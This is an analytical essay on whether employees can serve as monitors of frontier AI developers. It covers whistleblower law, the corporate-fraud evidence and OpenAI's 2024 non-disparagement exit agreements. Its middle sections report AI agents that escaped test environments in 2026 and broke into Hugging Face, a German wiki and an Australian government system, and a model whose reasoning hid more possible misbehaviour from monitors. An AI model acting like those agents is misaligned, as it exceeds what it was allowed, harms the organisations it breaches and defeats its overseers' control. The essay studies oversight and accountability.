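# Employees as the public's best-informed monitors of frontier AI developers

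## What outsiders cannot see and what employees know

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, and mostly decide for themselves when the testing is sufficient and how much of it to publish. Their staff therefore learn a good deal about safety before regulators or the public do, and some of it never leaves the company. This is why some people propose that employees serve as monitors, meaning people who can observe a developer's conduct and report it to those it affects. The June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described developers' current and former employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" as long as there is no effective government oversight. An employee who reports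 suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower, although the law protects only some whistleblowers. "Insider" is a wider term that also includes contractors, board members and former employees.

Outsiders can rarely tell on their own whether a developer cut a safety test short to meet a release date. The company's report on the model will give scores and perhaps a method, but seldom the original timetable or who shortened it. In April 2025, people involved in OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that testers had only days to examine the new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, from the whistleblower support group AIWI, lists the same disclosure and adds that testers had worked on earlier versions of the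 models than the ones OpenAI released. It also says that some dangerous capabilities had surfaced only two months into GPT-4's testing, so a test lasting days would probably have missed them.

### Five kinds of hidden information

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something that matters to another party who cannot check it. The usual remedy is monitoring, in which somebody watches what the first party does, compares it with a rule or a promise, and reports to the second. This is difficult with AI developers because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices is what the developers deliberately disclose.

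Test results are the most obvious thing for a company to hide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe because they don't generate the user complaints, outside research and press coverage that public products do (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). They may also run with fewer restraints. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may have permission to edit code or launch training runs. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than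 two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and said many colleagues doubted that the companies could release them safely. The existence of such models was already public because both companies had publicised mathematical results from them, but the sources added that the companies had trouble controlling them.

Security failures include break-ins, leaks, and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaping their test environments. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed nothing until independent researchers revealed it. In this case, outsiders found out without a whistleblower, but late.

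A developer may also break its own internal commitments, for example to run a certain test before every release or to keep a certain level of cybersecurity. Even when a company publishes its commitments, hardly anyone outside can see whether it keeps them, which is why Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* calls whistleblowers "likely the only way" for the public to find out about a breach.

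Outsiders also cannot see the reasons behind a company's decisions. Months before OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed executives to say that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and its account appears in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company took all such concerns seriously. The messages show that executives were warned and put the schedule first, which no inspection of the damage at Hugging Face could have revealed, though they do not prove that closer monitoring would have stopped the attack.

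### Who can see what

Employees are one group of monitors among several, and each of the others has something that employees lack.

| Monitor | What they can see | How soon | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their own team's work in detail; other teams' work as far as access rules allow | As it happens | The developer, for pay and for continued access |
| Board members | Whatever they ask for, mostly in management's summaries | At meetings, or when someone alerts them | Executives, for accurate briefings |
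| Third-party evaluators | Models, records and staff within an agreed scope | Before a release or after an incident, for days or months | The developer, for access and for terms of publication |
| Regulators | Mandatory summaries and incident reports; more under subpoena | Quarterly, or days after an incident | The developer's honesty, and tips about what to ask for |
| Journalists | Documents and accounts that sources bring them | Weeks to years later | Sources who will take the risk |

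A board has the most authority, since it can overrule or replace executives, but it works part-time from papers that those executives prepare. It may also do little when warned. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that OpenAI staff raised concerns about lax security with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

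Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices. They bring expertise and some independence, and can find things the staff have overlooked. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators see only what the developer lets them see. OpenAI's account, *Strengthening safety with external testing*, describes giving them early model versions and "select evaluation results". After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had six days inside OpenAI.

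The terms have since improved. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. An evaluator may therefore hear an employee's concern and be unable to publish it, which makes evaluators a poor substitute for employees when the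 only evidence is what someone said in a meeting.

Regulators, unlike evaluators and journalists, can compel disclosure, but current statutes require little of it. California's SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use every quarter and to report incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper found in January 2026 that neither law gives the state the underlying test data or any independent means of verification. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. Officials can obtain much more by subpoena, but they have to know that a document might exist before they can demand it. When California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, the incidents were already public.

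Journalists and independent security researchers have no right of access, though researchers have found some of OpenAI's weaknesses from outside. In July 2026, the security company Hacktron reported a way into OpenAI's systems that could have exposed OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to DT Next. Of the five kinds of hidden information, security failures are the ones outsiders are most likely to find on their own.

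### Four premises and their weak points

The case for relying on employees is that they find out early, they understand what they see, there are many of them, and some of them will speak up.

Estimates of how much earlier employees know things are rough. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, on Redwood Research's blog, Buck and Anders guess that private access to one company is worth about as much as seeing semi-public information 2.5 months early. Their estimate is for a well-connected researcher who already hears the industry's gossip, so a legislator or an ordinary citizen would be further behind. Some gaps have been longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten. Buck and Anders expected the lead to shrink while competition forced quick releases,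 and to grow again if companies began holding back their best models. The debate Mills describes, over whether to keep future models in-house, suggests that the lead will grow.

Employees learn things early but see only part of what their company is doing, because developers compartmentalize information. Buck and Anders reckon that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an informed outsider and the chief executive. That employee still learns little about rival companies. Good security restricts access further, so measures that keep out spies will also keep an honest engineer from noticing what another team has skipped. According to NDTV, anyone who could read OpenAI's code could for years see the details of many projects, and the company has now set out to tighten its systems.

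The strongest of the four claims is that employees understand what they see, at least on technical matters. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that few people outside the companies understand either the technology or the culture, so employees can detect risks far better than "hypothetical regulators". AIWI is an advocate, and it is comparing employees with regulators who do not yet exist, but few would dispute that employees are better placed to detect risks. However, an employee can understand one part of a company's work and still misread the whole. An engineer who sees a test cancelled, for example, may not know that another team ran it the week before. Informed colleagues also disagree. Buck and Anders know some company staff whose view of the danger shifted moderately once they had inside information, and others who report that theirs changed little. An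 employee's warning may therefore contain a new fact or a judgement that colleagues would dispute, and outsiders need to know which.

Concealment fails if a single person talks, so it is harder when more people know. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows of a problem has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87 per cent when a hundred people know and about 10 per cent when five do. The chance of a report therefore depends on how many employees know the particular fact, and compartments keep that number low. The assumption of independence is also generous, because colleagues share a mission, friends and a financial interest, and these loyalties can keep all hundred silent together. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees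 may censor themselves before outside reviewers, particularly if they would all gain from a release or a rise in the company's value.

Some employees do speak out. AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Fear of retaliation is the obstacle. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in fifteen industries and found that 57 to 67 per cent of cases involved retaliation, meaning dismissal or another penalty because of the report. Their sample includes only well-known people who came forward, so it cannot show how many others kept quiet. Anonymity offers limited protection. One of AIWI's sixteen cases concerns a custom version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team built to compare news stories based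 on leaks with internal messages and documents, in order to identify which employees had access to the leaked information.

### Contracts and shares

Employees who speak out can risk losing their jobs. Most private employment in the United States is at-will, which means the employer may dismiss a worker at any time for almost any reason the law does not forbid, and the worker may leave just as freely. A whistleblower law forbids employers from dismissing workers for making disclosures it covers. If the employer retaliates anyway, the employee can sue or complain to an agency, and may win compensation or the job back.

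A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, is a contract not to reveal specified non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it rests entirely on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but the Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observes that such agreements still deter people because nobody can be sure beforehand what a court will do.

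Developers also pay staff partly in shares or share-like units, which employees earn by staying for a set period. Equity they have earned is vested. The rest is unvested, and employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit it. A clawback cancels or takes back vested equity. While a company is private, its staff have few ways to turn even vested shares into money. The usual one is a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of what they own.

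### Where a report can go

A worried employee will often begin with a manager, who can fix a problem fastest but may have caused it. The board can overrule the manager. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties where a law applies. A legislator can hold hearings and change the law but has no direct say over a particular release. An evaluator can judge technical evidence but cannot force anyone to act on it. Information given to the press reaches everyone, including competitors and hostile governments.

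Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* sorts these recipients into three levels: the employer, government bodies, and the public, which includes the press and all other outside parties, even specialist safety organisations. American law makes a similar distinction. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Nolan quotes, says that existing law generally protects California whistleblowers when they report internally or to the government, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected. This is awkward because those groups may understand a technical warning better than the officials to whom employees can report with legal protection.

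People also change whom they report to. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the first reports went outside the organisation, while over 80 per cent of the last ones did. Distrust of internal channels may be one reason for AI staff to do the same. Many insiders interviewed for *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign for published whistleblowing policies, did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system.

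### Legitimate secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Institute for Law and AI notes that if the law shielded every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's methods or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Even figures that sound harmless can be sensitive. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosing how a developer divides its computing power may reveal its research strategy and could push competitors to speed up.

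Keeping other secrets protects the public. Stolen weights would let a hostile state or a criminal run a model without its safeguards. Details of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it, and a description of the safeguards could help someone evade them. Records of what users typed contain personal data that employees should not share. Not every insider with access is well-intentioned. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a former OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

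Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny but accept that many details should stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. An employee can often make the same division. Reporting that a test lasted four days, or that an executive overrode a promise, reveals nothing about how to build or steal a model. Security failures are harder to report safely, because a description precise enough for a regulator to check may also be precise enough for an attacker to use.

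## Who has brought hidden facts to light

Corporate fraud gives researchers far more cases than AI does for testing whether employees are the main source of hidden information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to establish who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed only 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, though this was more than any other group.

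### Who exposes corporate fraud

The three economists started with 2,171 class actions, in which shareholders jointly sue a company for allegedly misleading them. They kept suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, the threshold earlier researchers use to separate frivolous claims from serious ones. Companies almost always settle these suits without admitting anything, so some of the 216 cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud.

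For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles to find who had started the exposure. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins is famous as the Enron whistleblower, for example, but they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already coming out when she spoke. A research assistant and at least one of the economists coded each case separately, and the economists recoded every case a year later.

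In 64 cases the company's own managers or board revealed the fraud. The table below shows who revealed it in the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share by size of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short-sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) | 22 | 14% | 14% |
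| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Journalists and other publications | 20 | 13% | 24% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees exposed about 17 per cent of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The true figure is probably somewhat higher. The researchers admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off the reporter or analyst who got the credit. Their sample also leaves out frauds that an employee stopped early by telling a manager, and frauds that never came out because everyone kept quiet.

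Inside information raised a potential detector's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the economists gave more weight to the larger cases. They concluded that the cost of gathering information deters outsiders from investigating small frauds but matters little when the stakes are high.

These proportions won't apply directly to AI. Analysts, short-sellers and auditors together exposed 59 of the 152 frauds, and all three study a company's finances, where a skipped safety test may not show up. That would make employees more important at an AI developer. But fraud is plainly illegal, whereas a rushed test may be lawful, so an employee who sees one has to decide whether it is serious enough to report.

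### What rewards and penalties did

Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward than most. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds in the sample (41 per cent), compared with 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 per cent).

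The rewards do not seem to have attracted more false accusations, since 37 per cent of the health care suits turned out to be frivolous, against 58 per cent elsewhere. (These were shareholders' suits, so they are only an indirect measure of how honest the employees were.) The difference in employees' share of the cases remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for how heavily the government regulates an industry and how many layers of management its companies have. Still, 17 cases is not many, and something else about health care could explain part of the difference. This reward would also seldom reach an employee of an AI developer, because a rushed safety test would rarely cost the government money that it could recover.

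Most of the employees who spoke out suffered professionally for it. In 37 per cent of employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those who were named, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, is the closest parallel to an AI safety researcher, because he came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His co-workers shunned him, and he later said he would not do it again. Jim Alderson of the hospital company Quorum lost his job and moved through five towns in ten years, though he eventually received $70 million. These employees had all decided that speaking out was worth the risk, so the colleagues who kept quiet may have had even more to lose.

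Journalists did better. Within a year of exposing a fraud, 18 per cent had been promoted and none demoted, compared with 10 per cent promoted and 12 per cent demoted among similar reporters at the same publications. A reporter and an employee who acts as their source can therefore have opposite interests in how much the story reveals about the employee's identity.

The whistleblowers' motives were mixed. About a third seem to have wanted to avoid legal liability. In 29 per cent of the cases with a named whistleblower, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for reporting internally or the employee had gone public in revenge for being fired. A resentful employee may still be telling the truth, but anyone who receives the report has a reason to check it against documents.

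Stronger legal protection did not visibly increase employees' role in exposing fraud. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting, and strengthened employees' protection against dismissal. The share of exposed frauds that employees revealed then fell from 18 to 13 per cent, while the share that auditors revealed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Only five employee cases came after the Act, so the fall could easily be chance. But Dyck and colleagues also suggest that protection might do little because an employee who keeps the job can still lose friends and any prospect of promotion, and the job is worth nothing if the fraud bankrupts the company.

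### Reports that stay inside companies

Managers can fix a problem after an internal complaint before it becomes a scandal. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, companies that received more reports faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) warn against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a troubled company. They think it shows that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

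Managers who welcome complaints may also run their companies better in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. It does mean that counting internal complaints would be a poor way to tell which AI developer is the most dangerous, because staff at the company with the fewest may be the most afraid to complain.

The complaints in this study also differ from warnings about AI safety. A company that hears early about theft or harassment usually saves money by acting. Acting on a safety warning may mean delaying a product, and most of the people who would benefit are outsiders who don't know about the warning. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack reached the right people, but those people went ahead with the tests anyway.

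There is little evidence on how often reports turn out to be true. Welch, writing on the website of NAVEX, which supplied the data, says that second-hand reports are more credible than people used to think. This would matter at AI developers, where many employees will hear of a problem only from a colleague on another team. However, NAVEX sells reporting systems, and a manager can check a report of theft far more easily than a prediction that a model will be dangerous.

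### How the agent incidents of 2026 became public

In 2026 several developers' AI agents got into outside systems without permission, and the public learned of the best-known case from the victim. On 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Employees can only report what someone at the company has noticed, so OpenAI's staff may have had nothing to report before then.

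Outsiders also found the German wiki incident. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September that researchers Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, had discovered it in late August. Stan (2026) writes in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that nobody had tipped them off. They came across more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a site for programmers, while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents.

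They had several reasons to suspect OpenAI. Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", public server logs pointed to Microsoft machines of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. The site's moderator had begun deleting the agents' pages in June, so the effects were openly visible for more than two months before anyone publicly connected them with OpenAI.

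The edits could not show what OpenAI knew, so Seetharaman and Satter relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. Four said that some of the company's investigators wanted a wider inquiry, but others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI replied that its lawyers had not discouraged any investigation, and that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach.

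OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published its story (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). In its statement, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident, and it argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Officials had not obtained the information for the public either. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki incident from OpenAI but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

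Other discoveries followed quickly once people knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) reported that by 9 September the Nightingale researchers had found multiple other websites that the agents had apparently used. OpenAI's own review then uncovered cases that outsiders would have struggled to find. In June, for example, a model accessed non-public systems at Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. Around the end of September OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents. According to ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*, OpenAI said that a notice did not necessarily mean a break-in and was meant to let the recipient check for damage.

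Other developers have also disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams says Google and Meta have also reported agents escaping from tests. Companies sometimes publicise misuse by others. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it had detected in September and taken steps to shut down, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

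A developer's own review is indispensable because it can search records that nobody else may open. But the developer decides when to look and how much to publish. Members of the European Parliament complained about this after the wiki incident. Benton (2026) reports that they wanted the EU's AI Office to use its own powers rather than leave companies to report on themselves.

### Eleven disclosures compared

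The table lists these cases alongside several in which the information came from insiders or a leak. Delays run from the event unless the table gives another starting point.

| What became known | First public source | Delay | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testers had only days to examine o3 | People involved in the testing, through the Financial Times, April 2025 | Weeks at most | Released o3 the same month |
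| Hackers used Anthropic's AI in a campaign against other organisations | Anthropic, November 2025 | Two months from detection | Acted to stop the campaign and notify those affected |
| Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Three days | OpenAI identified its own agents four days later |
| Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic, July 2026 | Up to four months | Disclosed a fourth incident in September |
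| OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki | Independent researchers, through Reuters, September 2026 | About four months | Confirmed it and promised a framework for reporting incidents |
| OpenAI officials already knew about the wiki | Unnamed people, through Reuters, September 2026 | Weeks from when officials learned | Denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation |
| The agents had used further websites | Independent researchers, September 2026 | Two to four months | Did not say how many sites were involved |
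| OpenAI's Astra model had a design that hid more of its reasoning | Press article, source unknown, September 2026 | Unknown | Investigated the suspected leak |
| Staff had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack | Internal messages, through the New York Times, September 2026 | More than two months from the attack, longer from the warning | Said that it took such concerns seriously |
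| An OpenAI model had entered an Australian government system | OpenAI's own review, by October 2026 | Up to four months | Said that the model had not accessed individual medical records |
| Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal AI bill | Leaked text, leaker unknown, autumn 2026 | Unknown | Defended the draft, then promised to rewrite part of it |

These eleven cases are not a random sample. Most concern OpenAI, and nine come from a few months when reporters and researchers were paying unusual attention to runaway agents. The selection deliberately includes different kinds of source, so counting the rows does not show what share of disclosures comes from insiders. Adding the leak of OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, or the rest of the sixteen anonymous disclosures that AIWI counted, would make insiders look more important.

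Journalists also conceal their sources' identities, usually for good reason. "People familiar with the matter" may be employees, lawyers, investors or board members. Details can change in the retelling. Nolan describes the Reuters sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet, while Reuters says only that they were familiar with the matter and that officials kept the incident secret. A story that appears to come from outside research may also have begun with a private tip, although the researchers' account of their search makes this unlikely in the wiki case.

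### Decisions and traces

Even so, the cases suggest that insiders and outsiders tend to reveal different things. When an agent breaks into a server or writes on a public website, it leaves evidence on machines the developer doesn't control, where the victim or other outsiders can find and check it. A decision to shorten a test or ignore a warning may leave evidence only in the company's messages and employees' memories. The public learned of the o3 timetable, the executives' reply to the warning and the officials' silence about the wiki only because somebody with access talked or passed on a document.

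The wiki incident fits poorly with the claim that employees are the public's best monitors. People at OpenAI knew about the incident, but as far as the reporting shows, outsiders exposed it, and insiders explained what the company had known. That explanation changed the story from one about failing to control agents to one about failing to disclose an incident.

The Hugging Face attack had already shown that OpenAI's agents could escape, which also gave the researchers a reason to look for more. Dyck and colleagues found something similar in large frauds, where the stakes were high enough for outsiders to investigate. Outsiders would have less reason to investigate a problem that has caused no visible incident, in a model that a company uses only internally.

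Technical designs are harder to classify. OpenAI itself published the finding that Astra's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A press article in September made the design behind the change public, and OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Outside testers could have measured the effect on a released model without learning the cause. Knowing the cause helps people judge whether the next model will be worse, but it is also the kind of information competitors would most want.

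The leaked Anthropic bill showed what the company was asking for, but Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had read the bill closely, still found the company's reasons confusing. He says the draft would have let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. It would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

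Wiblin also complains that the secrecy made it hard for both insiders and outsiders to object. Employees can't monitor a policy that a few colleagues are negotiating privately. Anthropic had also shown the draft to people outside the company, so the leaker may not have worked there.

Motives are the hardest thing for outsiders to observe, and insiders' claims about them are the easiest to dispute. The wiki's edits were open to anyone, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether its lawyers had resisted a wider inquiry, so readers had to weigh four anonymous accounts against the company's denial. The emails about monitoring were harder to dispute, but the New York Times did not report on them until 29 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. That was more than two months after the attack that might have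 been prevented.

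## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Between 2019 and May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. The equity consisted of units that worked much like shares and gave staff a claim on OpenAI's profits. The promise also barred former employees from revealing that it existed, so those who kept it could not explain their silence.

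### From the departures to the reversal

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. They had jointly led its superalignment team, which worked on the risks of very powerful AI models. Sutskever posted a warm farewell message, while Leike wrote only "I resigned". For several days people speculated about whether executives had forced the two out or they were protesting against a secret project.

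Leike said on 17 May that he thought OpenAI had moved away from a culture that put safety first. The same day the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, offered a reason why other former employees had said so little. She had read the company's exit agreement, which forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

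After publication, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. On 22 May Piper published a second report in Vox, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and OpenAI announced the same day that it would drop the clause. The company wrote to former staff on 23 May, six days after the first report.

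### How the documents worked together

When they joined OpenAI, employees agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or forfeit their vested units. A general release is usually a waiver of legal claims against an employer, so the requirement looked routine. Employees saw the release itself only when they left, and its restrictions went much further than a waiver.

| Document | Who signed it for OpenAI | What it did |
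|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancelled the vested units of leavers who signed no release within 60 days; let the company reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero; let it decide who could sell |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people | Told leavers that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units |
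| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Banned criticism for life, banned disclosure of the agreement's terms, and made signatories liable for damages |

The 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of the release. Signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation. The quoted wording makes no exception for true statements. Signatories also promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke either promise. This liability had no cap, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost its writer more than they owned.

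Each document covered a case that the others did not. An employee who refused to sign the release was subject to the 60-day rule, and one who signed and later spoke out faced a claim for damages. An employee who kept the units still needed OpenAI's permission to sell them, because the company was private and decided who could take part in its tender offers.

In two cases that Vox examined, the release expired after seven days, even though the underlying rule allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to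 take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Most people gave in and signed the exit agreement. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. That threat was easier to defend because he would still own the units, though they would be worth very little to him while he could not sell them.

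A court might well have refused to enforce the release. A contract generally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and OpenAI was giving employees equity they had already earned. The company could have argued that employees accepted the condition when they joined, but they had not seen what they would have to sign.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecasting. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree but changed little. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He then refused to sign the exit papers.

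He gave his reasons in reply to a LessWrong post by simeon_c, a user who had suggested raising money to compensate him. He had put his own money at risk to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in future, although he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

Published figures for Kokotajlo's stake differ. A June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, gives roughly $1.7 million, based on his own account, while TIME gives about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant his family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up.

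These numbers are roughly consistent. If $1.7 million was 85 per cent of the total, the family had about $2 million, including $300,000 outside the equity. TIME may have rounded up, used a later price for the units, or mistaken the family's total wealth for the value of the stake. Neither published figure can be exact, because units in a private company have no daily market price.

Accounts also differ on whether Kokotajlo lost the money. When Piper first wrote about him, he had publicly confirmed that he had to surrender his equity to leave without signing the exit agreement. But in its message of 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units whether or not their holder had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his on those terms. He was prepared to give up $1.7 million, since he couldn't have known in April that he would keep it, but speaking out did not cost him that amount.

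The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied after he left, so he could not reveal everything he knew. But by refusing to sign, he avoided a further promise not to criticise the company and a ban on disclosing that it had asked for one. He could therefore confirm in public what signatories could not, and he later helped organise the right-to-warn letter of June 2024.

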